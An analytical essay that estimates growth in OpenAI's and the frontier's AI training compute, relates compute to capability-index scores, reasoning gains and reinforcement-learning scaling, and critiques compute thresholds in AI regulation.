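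The growth rate is still uncertain when all the models since GPT-4 are used. A log-linear regression through GPT-4, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Astra gives growth of 2.5 times a year, with a 90 percent interval from 0.8 to 8. Even if every compute estimate is exactly right, the data are compatible with a slow decline, with the frontier trend, and with growth well above it. Epoch AI had more models to work with when it fitted OpenAI's growth from August 2017 to May 2024, and it kept only those that had ranked among the company's ten largest. It found growth of 5 times a year, but the 90 percent interval still ran from 3 to 10.

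### Flagship models and record runs

A flagship model is the one a developer presents as its main and best general product. A record run uses more training compute than any run before it. OpenAI's flagships were record runs often enough that many people treated the two as the same thing.

In the five years from GPT-3 to GPT-5, OpenAI's training compute grew by a factor of 2.7 a year. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, which came out a month before GPT-5, the compute used in the industry's largest training run grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. Only the second rate matches the frontier trend.

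OpenAI's training compute had plateaued before, in the two years after GPT-3 came out in May 2020. The largest OpenAI model on Epoch AI's list of notable models from then through April 2022 was the image model DALL·E 2, at 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 10 percent more than GPT-3. In the same period Google trained PaLM, a language model, with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times as much as GPT-3. A forecaster who looked only at OpenAI in the spring of 2022 might have concluded that scaling had ended, less than a year before GPT-4 came out. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest run by far but probably not an industry record, because Grok 3, released ten days earlier, used about twice the compute.

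Leaving GPT-5 out of the series removes the dip, but OpenAI still falls below the trend. Between GPT-4.5 and Astra, the compute used in its largest training run grew about 2.2 times a year, or 1.6 to 3.3 times if Astra used two to six times as much compute as GPT-4.5.

The training compute of other developers' best models also grew slowly. According to Epoch AI, most of them stayed below three times GPT-4's compute for two and a half years, which is growth of at most 1.55 times a year. Growth of 5 times a year would have multiplied compute by 56 over the same period.

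Both can be true because they describe different models. Epoch AI chooses models for the frontier trend by ranking them by compute, so a few very large runs can sustain the growth however well the models perform. In this period those runs included the Grok models and Llama 4 Behemoth, while most developers relied on post-training. GPT-5 may not have qualified for the top five. Its median compute estimate is lower than those for Grok 3, Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and Behemoth, and about the same as that for Google's Gemini Ultra from 2023.

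Charts of the single largest run hide pauses completely. Poleg, in *Frontier training compute*, plots the running maximum of Epoch AI's estimates month by month, up to August 2026, and reads it as continued exponential growth. A running maximum takes the highest value so far:

M(t) = the largest C among all models released up to date t

The chart is a fair record of the most compute anyone is known to have used up to each date, but it can't show what most developers were doing. The line can't fall, so it doesn't change when a developer halves the size of its runs. If the industry stops growing, the line goes flat, which looks the same as a gap in the data.

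Taking the highest estimate also tends to select overestimates. Suppose ten models used the same compute and each estimate had a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of three of the true value, the standard for Epoch AI's best grade. The highest of the ten estimates would typically be almost three times too high. If the errors stayed the same size, this would raise the whole line without making it steeper. But developers now disclose less than in 2020, so the errors have probably grown, which would exaggerate recent growth. Fitting a line to the top five or ten models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

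### Steadier measures of growth

The hardware has grown more smoothly than the models. Epoch AI broke down the growth in frontier training compute since 2018 and found that each year the number of chips in a run grew by a factor of 1.69, the speed of each chip by 1.41, and the length of the run by 1.53. Together these give growth of 3.6 times a year, a little under the 4.2 times that Epoch AI measured directly for the same group of models, mainly because many models lack a figure for one of the three factors. The number of chips and their speed together account for 2.4 times a year.

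OpenAI's training clusters kept roughly to that pace. The 25,000 A100s reported in the GPT-4 leak had a combined peak speed of 7.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The middle estimate for GPT-4.5, 63,000 H100s, comes to 6.2 × 10¹⁹, and Astra's 100,000 Blackwell GPUs come to 2.5 × 10²⁰. Peak speed therefore grew 2.9 times a year up to GPT-4.5 and 2.5 times a year from there to Astra. *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, the Superintelligence newsletter's account of an Epoch AI study, gives the same 2.5 times a year for leading AI supercomputers.

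OpenAI's total computing power grew faster than its clusters did. From the electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed and the chips it had likely installed, Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The total grew by a factor of about 4 a year, and it grew fastest in 2025, the year OpenAI released GPT-5.

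| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 |
| OpenAI's total computing power, 2023–2025 | 4 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips, since 2023 | 1.5 |

The two spending figures come from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which put Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Computing power grows faster than spending because chips keep delivering more performance per dollar. If OpenAI's spending triples each year and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much performance, its computing power can grow about 4.5 times a year, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 to 2025.

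Chip sales show how much growth the whole industry can sustain. Their growth slowed from about 6 times a year in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush to buy Nvidia's H100, to 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

None of these series measures a training run directly, because a developer can use more chips for experiments and serving users while the final run stays small, as happened in 2025. The hardware series do show how large a run could be, much more reliably than compute estimates for four models.

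### The case for a temporary pause

If GPT-5 was a temporary departure from the trend, the reasons for it should have weakened by now, and most have. Post-training has become expensive enough that spending on pretraining is competitive again. OpenAI has rebuilt its pretraining, and GPT-5.5 and Astra both came from larger efforts.

OpenAI could also grow its training runs faster than its total computing power. Astra's 100,000 GPUs are equivalent to about 255,000 H100s, or 15 percent of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of its computing power when the run ended. GPT-4.5's cluster was probably closer to 30 percent of the total in mid-2024. Returning to that share would double the size of a run without any new chips.

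But a "temporary" slowdown could mean either that growth returns to its old rate from OpenAI's current level, or that OpenAI also makes up the lost ground. To return by September 2028 to the trend of 5x growth a year since GPT-4, OpenAI would need a training run of 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is 200 times Astra's compute and would require 14x growth a year for two years. Even returning to a trend of 4x a year would require almost 8x growth a year. OpenAI's chip supply has not grown that fast in any year for which figures are available, so a full return to the trend is very unlikely.

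Josh You of Epoch AI gave a more modest forecast in late 2025, telling Transformer that he did not expect a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. The trend from GPT-4 would have reached that level in August 2025, so his forecast implied a delay of at least 17 months. The estimate of 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP for all of Astra's training is consistent with this forecast, although the run could have passed 10²⁷ FLOP if OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic.

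### The case for lasting slower growth

About a third of past growth in frontier training compute came from longer training runs, and that source of growth has to run out. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, because chips and training methods keep improving and a developer that starts later can use better ones.

A simple version of the calculation gives nearly the same result. Suppose a developer wants as much effective compute as possible by a fixed date. A run of length L has to start L years before that date, with the chips and methods of the time. If these improve at a continuous rate g, the result is proportional to:

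L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.35, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4, and the best run length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's median is also 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Run lengths have grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. At that pace the largest runs reach the limit around May 2027, though any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is plausible.

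Once runs stop getting longer, training compute growth falls from 5 times a year to about 3.6, unless developers add chips faster. Epoch AI made a similar comparison and found that the compute frontier models' clusters could have supplied in one year grew only 3.2 times a year.

OpenAI is further from the limit, since its large runs have probably lasted only three to four months. Extending a 90-day run to 8.6 months would nearly triple its compute but delay the release.

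Money is not yet the tightest limit. Astra's cluster cost roughly $480 million for a 90-day run, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's expansion and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Financing will get harder if training costs keep growing at Epoch AI's estimate of 3.5 times a year, which would turn $480 million into about $20 billion in three years.

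The total supply of compute is a harder limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. If they started at 20 percent and quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, they would hold about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production. Continuing to quadruple would then require the world's AI investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

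OpenAI's power forecast suggests a milder slowdown. The company had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12, its power capacity would grow 2.5 times a year, compared with 3 times a year before. Chips also do more calculation per watt each year, so computing capacity would still grow more than threefold a year. A one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, so developers can't easily change their plans for 2028 much after 2026.

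Data could become the limit sooner than any of these, but it is the least certain constraint. If a developer scales parameters and training text in balance, each grows with the square root of compute. Nesov sketched GPT-4.5 as using almost 80 trillion tokens for 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At that rate of growth, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 460 trillion tokens, well above the 300 trillion he considered unlikely for GPT-5. Developers can reduce the need for new text by repeating existing text, generating more with models, or spending the compute on reinforcement learning instead.

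### A range for the next two years

The evidence for a pause and the evidence for slower growth are fairly consistent. OpenAI has resumed larger runs and has the chips for much larger ones, but its hardware supports slower growth than the frontier trend. The next table projects the compute of OpenAI's largest run to September 2028, starting from Astra's 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Growth per year from Astra | Basis | FLOP in September 2028 |
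|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Chip sales and leading clusters | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | OpenAI's power and spending | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 4 | OpenAI's total computing power | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |
| 5 | Frontier trend | 1.8 × 10²⁸ |

Growth of 3 to 4 times a year is the easiest to defend, because OpenAI's fleet has grown about 4 times a year and its planned power allows somewhat more than 3. Astra's own compute is uncertain by roughly a factor of two, which matters about as much as the choice between those rates.

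Growth will not be even within the two years. A 90-day training run on all 400,000 GPUs at Abilene would use about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If OpenAI released the model in May 2027, training compute would have grown by a factor of about 7 a year since Astra, which would look like a new acceleration. Measured from GPT-4, it would have grown by a factor of 3.2 a year, the same rate as from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

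## Projecting capability from compute

GPT-5 probably took about a quarter of GPT-4.5's training compute, yet it scored higher on most tests. Effective compute, which includes the gains from better methods, can still rise from each model to the next, but only if reasoning methods are credited with a separate, roughly tenfold gain. Researchers estimate that gain from test scores, which effective compute is supposed to predict.

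### Two generations compared

Epoch AI compared how much test scores rose from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. For each step, it chose tests that AI researchers cited widely at the time and that the older model struggled with. It found large gains, measured in percentage points, both times. The two steps needed different tests because newer models had come close to the maximum score on the ones that GPT-3 could do at all. OpenAI's o3 had reached 93 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and o4-mini had reached 99 percent on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

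METR has estimated time horizons for GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. That is 5.2 doublings in 33 months, then 4.6 doublings in 29 months, so each doubling took a little over six months in both periods. But training compute grew about 70-fold in the first period and 2.4-fold in the second.

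Epoch AI calls its comparison of test scores naive. Choosing tests that the older model did badly on leaves room for a large gain each time, so the finding of two large gains partly reflects the choice of tests. The baseline is also uncertain because Epoch AI had no results for the original GPT-4 on three of the tests. It used later versions instead and treated the resulting gains as a loose lower bound, which assumes the later versions were at least as good as the original. But for two of the tests it used the June 2023 version, which may have been worse. Epoch AI's capability index puts that version four points below the original, although the intervals overlap.

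### Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each test has a curve that relates a model's capability to its expected score:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and s is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI estimates all these values together from many models' scores on many tests. Old and new tests are on the same scale because some models have scores on both.

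On such a curve, going from 90 to 95 percent takes 3.7 times as large a rise in capability as going from 50 to 55, a difference that is lost when comparing percentage points. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and a 10-point difference should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

The scores below come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release.

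| Model | Training compute (multiple of GPT-4) | Index score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 | no firm estimate | 158.7 | 156.4–161.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33 | not yet in the data | |

The score rose 11 points from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 as compute grew tenfold, then another 12 points from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, although compute fell by three quarters. GPT-4's interval is wide, but the top of GPT-4.5's interval is more than 10 points below GPT-5's score. GPT-4o scores 129, so if SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built GPT-5 on GPT-4o's base model, 21 points would have come from post-training and longer answers, with no new pretraining run.

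Epoch AI fits separate lines to the record-setting models with and without reasoning. The line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others. GPT-4.5 was 2 points above the non-reasoning line and 6 below the reasoning line. This fits both sides of the argument about its launch, since it was good for a model without reasoning, but such models were falling behind. Reasoning may not explain all of the difference in speed. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that growth in the best score sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

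Astra has only a projected score. Extending the reasoning line to its release date gives 165, with an interval from 162 to 171. By November, Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was one of the two highest-scoring models on the index, according to Epoch AI. But when Epoch AI tried both models on its own work, neither met the standard it expects of its employees.

That result points to a limit of the index, which is only as reliable as the tests it is based on. Developers can train for particular tests, and scores for older models move by a point or so when Epoch AI adds new data. But the index does agree with METR's measure. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 24-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 implies a 27-fold increase in the time horizon, close to the 25-fold increase METR found.

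### Whether effective compute restores the line

If training efficiency grew 3 times a year from GPT-4's release, effective compute comes to:

GPT-4.5: 10 × 3^1.96 ≈ 86 times GPT-4

GPT-5: 2.4 × 3^2.40 ≈ 34 times GPT-4

GPT-5 is still well below GPT-4.5. The growth rate of efficiency is very uncertain, but it makes little difference to the order of the two models because they came out only five months apart. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that efficiency grows by a factor of about 4 a year, which gives 151 for GPT-4.5 and 67 for GPT-5. Efficiency would have had to grow by a factor of 26 a year for GPT-5 to match GPT-4.5.

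One published estimate is that high. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. It finds that the compute needed for a given level halves about every two months. At that rate, GPT-5 would have about one and a half times GPT-4.5's effective compute. But the paper measures capability by a composite of test scores, so the rate already includes any gains in those scores from reasoning.

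Release dates may also understate the time between the two models' methods. OpenAI settled GPT-4.5's design by about spring 2024. If it designed a new base model for GPT-5 a year later, growth of a little over 4 times a year would close the gap. If it reused GPT-4o's base model, GPT-5's pretraining methods were no newer than GPT-4.5's, and the gap is wider than calculated.

If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, GPT-5 exceeds GPT-4.5 in effective compute only when a further gain from reasoning is included. A tenfold gain from reasoning would bring GPT-5 to about 340 times GPT-4's effective compute, or four times GPT-4.5's.

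### The circularity

Epoch AI defines software progress as needing less compute to reach the same capability, so any improvement that compute doesn't explain counts as better software. Multiplying GPT-5's compute by a software gain estimated from its own scores would give an effective compute that matches those scores whatever they were, so the result wouldn't explain GPT-5's performance.

The factor of 10 is not quite that circular, because Epoch AI derived it mainly from o1 and other models before GPT-5. But the derivation relied on science and mathematics tests, the same kind of evidence that shows GPT-5 is the better model.

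A fairer check asks whether the factor gets the size of the improvement right as well as the order. This requires knowing how many index points a tenfold increase in compute is worth when methods stay the same. The Llama 3.1 models offer a rough answer, since Meta released them together and trained them on about the same amount of text. The largest has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest, so it took about 50 times the compute, and it scores 129.0 to the smaller model's 115.4. That is 8 points for each tenfold increase:

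GPT-4 to GPT-5: 10^(23.8 ÷ 8) ≈ 950 times the effective compute

Physical compute and ordinary efficiency growth account for a factor of 34. That leaves a factor of about 28 for reasoning, nearly three times the figure taken from the earlier models. Some excess is expected because OpenAI had scaled up reinforcement learning considerably since o1.

The same calculation gives GPT-4.5 only 27 times GPT-4's effective compute, rather than 86. Efficiency would then have grown by a factor of just 1.7 a year. GPT-5 would have 8 times GPT-4's effective compute before reasoning, and the gain from reasoning would have to be about 120-fold. A large gain from reasoning with slow growth in efficiency fits the scores just as well as a smaller gain with faster growth. The Llama slope is also uncertain, since the smallest model's interval is 17 points wide.

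### How the gain varies between tests

A single factor also hides large differences between subjects. Epoch AI found that the gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its longest thinking budget was four times as high on a set of competition mathematics problems as on the science test GPQA Diamond. For OpenAI's models, the gain was larger on the competition problems than on MATH, another mathematics test, while for Claude it was larger on MATH.

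Reasoning generally helps most where a program can check the answer. One exception is AidanBench, a test of open-ended and creative answers, where several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 despite its reputation for good writing. Epoch AI warns that tests tend to favour questions with checkable answers. An average over tests therefore probably overstates how much reasoning helps with work in general.

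Very large gains are also hypothetical because they are expressed in terms of pretraining runs that may not be possible. For example, saying that reasoning is worth 100 times more pretraining assumes that there is enough text for the larger run, and Epoch AI notes that there may not be.

### Ord's argument that the gains are costly to extend

Even if reasoning methods were worth a factor of ten or more once, a forecaster needs to know whether they can deliver it again. In October 2025, Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that they could not do so cheaply. He started from two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. Both show its score on the AIME mathematics competition, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used to answer. Each covers a 100-fold range:

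| A 100-fold increase in | AIME score rises | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for answering | from 20% to 80% | 30 |
| Compute for reinforcement learning | from 33% to 66% | about 16 |

A tenfold increase in training compute raises scores about half as much as a tenfold increase in the compute used to answer. Raising a score from 20 to 80 percent through training alone would therefore take about 10,000 times the training compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 is consistent with this, with a rise from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase.

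By the same rule, ten times as much reinforcement learning should raise scores about as much as tripling the answer length. Ord found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and o3 had ten times o1's reinforcement learning. On two tests, o3 needed three times as many tokens as GPT-5, so he suggested that GPT-5 had ten times o3's reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence about GPT-5's training, because a better base model could also have reduced the number of tokens needed.

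Ord then converted these ratios into steps between GPT versions. Training compute usually increases 100-fold from one version to the next. According to two earlier estimates, that is equivalent to a 1,000-fold increase in the compute used for answering. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as answering does, so the equivalent increase in reinforcement learning compute is a millionfold.

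Such poor returns did not matter while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the total, but Ord thought the leading developers would soon use as much compute for it as for pretraining. He expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute after GPT-5, and the later version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allowed for a hundredfold increase. After that, most further gains would have to come from longer answers, which a developer pays for on every query.

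Readers of *How Well Does RL Scale?* raised several objections on the forum where Ord also posted it:

- Longer answers stop helping at some point, and reinforcement learning raises that ceiling. GPT-4 would not match GPT-5 however long it worked. Ord agreed that this was where most of the benefit lay, but replied that users then have to pay for the longer answers to get it.
- Ord had linked the poor returns to how little a model learns from each answer in reinforcement learning. A reader whom he addresses as Jacob pointed out that a constant disadvantage of this kind would shift the curve without making it flatter. Returns diminish faster only if learning becomes less efficient as training goes on, for instance because answers get longer or the model overfits to its problems. Better data would help with the second. Jacob's guess implies that a step between GPT versions would take 1,000 to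 10,000 times the reinforcement learning, not a million. Ord accepted that his explanation did not fully fit the pattern, and stood by the pattern itself.
- Some skills are missing from ordinary text, and a model can learn them only through practice. Developers might then spend most of their compute on reinforcement learning even if its returns are poor.
- Customers may pay much more for a model that can finish much longer tasks. Ord doubted this for consumers, who pay about $1 a day and would not pay $1,000, but thought it more plausible for uses such as coding.

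Ord also said he expected progress to slow, though his main claim was that growth in compute would contribute less to it.

His claim about cost has held up better than his claim about computation per answer. OpenAI went back to larger pretraining runs in 2026, as one would expect if reinforcement learning was no longer cheap to scale. But the gains since then have not depended on far more computation per query. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found that Astra at its highest effort setting scored 7 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous top model, and cost about 15 percent more per task. OpenAI's Pro versions, which use extra compute on each answer, also score only slightly higher than the standard versions on Epoch AI's index, by 0.3 points for GPT-5 and 3 points for GPT-5.5.

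The millionfold figure is the least reliable part of the argument. It comes from multiplying two rough exchange rates and extending them far beyond the data. Jacob's alternative shows how much a moderate change in the slope alters the result.

### What a compute forecast would have got wrong in 2025

Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 had assumed that every tenfold increase in compute would add 11.4 index points, as it had from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The next table shows the scores this rate predicts for GPT-5 under different assumptions about its compute. The last two rows instead extend a line through the scores of earlier record-setting models, without using compute.

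| Basis of the forecast | Forecast for GPT-5 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's median for GPT-5's compute | 130.5 | −19.5 |
| Frontier trend, 10²⁷ FLOP | 145 | −5 |
| Hundredfold rule | 149 | −1 |
| Earlier models without reasoning | 138 | −12 |
| Earlier reasoning models | 150.5 | +0.5 |

The forecaster with the best information about compute makes the largest error, 19.5 points, which equals well over a year of progress at the recent rate. The hundredfold rule comes within a point of the right score only because two mistakes cancel out. It overstates GPT-5's compute by a factor of 40 and leaves out the gain from reasoning.

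The line through earlier reasoning models did best. It uses the five record-setting models from o1-mini in September 2024 to o3-pro in June 2025. Peter Wildeford's essay *GPT-5* similarly found at the time that the model's results almost exactly matched existing trends. However, this comparison makes the method look more useful for forecasting than it would have been. Epoch AI calculated these scores later, with data from newer models, and a forecaster in February 2025 would have had only two of the five points. The forecaster would also have had to know that reasoning models were the right group to follow, since the other line is 12 points too low.

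A trend over time also doesn't explain what caused the progress, so it can't show what would happen if developers could no longer add compute of any kind. That includes compute for experiments, which kept growing while GPT-5's final training run shrank.

### Rules that sort models by compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

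GPT-4.5 is above both thresholds. The median estimate for GPT-5, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the first and below the second, although the range calculated earlier implies about a one-in-five chance that GPT-5 is above both. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP may therefore include GPT-4.5 but leave out GPT-5, which scores 12 points higher.

The lower threshold has the same problem. DeepSeek reported that the base model for DeepSeek-R1 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. Reinforcement learning brings the total to about 4 × 10²⁴. R1 is therefore below even the European threshold, yet it scores 139.7 on the index, slightly above GPT-4.5, which used more than 50 times the compute. The largest Llama 3.1 model is above the threshold at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP but scores only 129.0. Lowering the threshold enough to include R1 would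 also include the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which scores 122.6.

Training compute still has an advantage over test scores, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before the model exists. Compute also separates models well when they differ greatly in size and share the same methods, as the Llama 3.1 models do. It is therefore a reasonable trigger for testing a model, but a poor measure of its capability. A rule can avoid part of this problem by applying to developers instead of single models. GPT-4.5 would have put OpenAI over a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the company's duties could then have covered GPT-5 regardless of that model's compute. Covering DeepSeek would have required a different test, since R1 was below the threshold and DeepSeek had no larger model that exceeded it.
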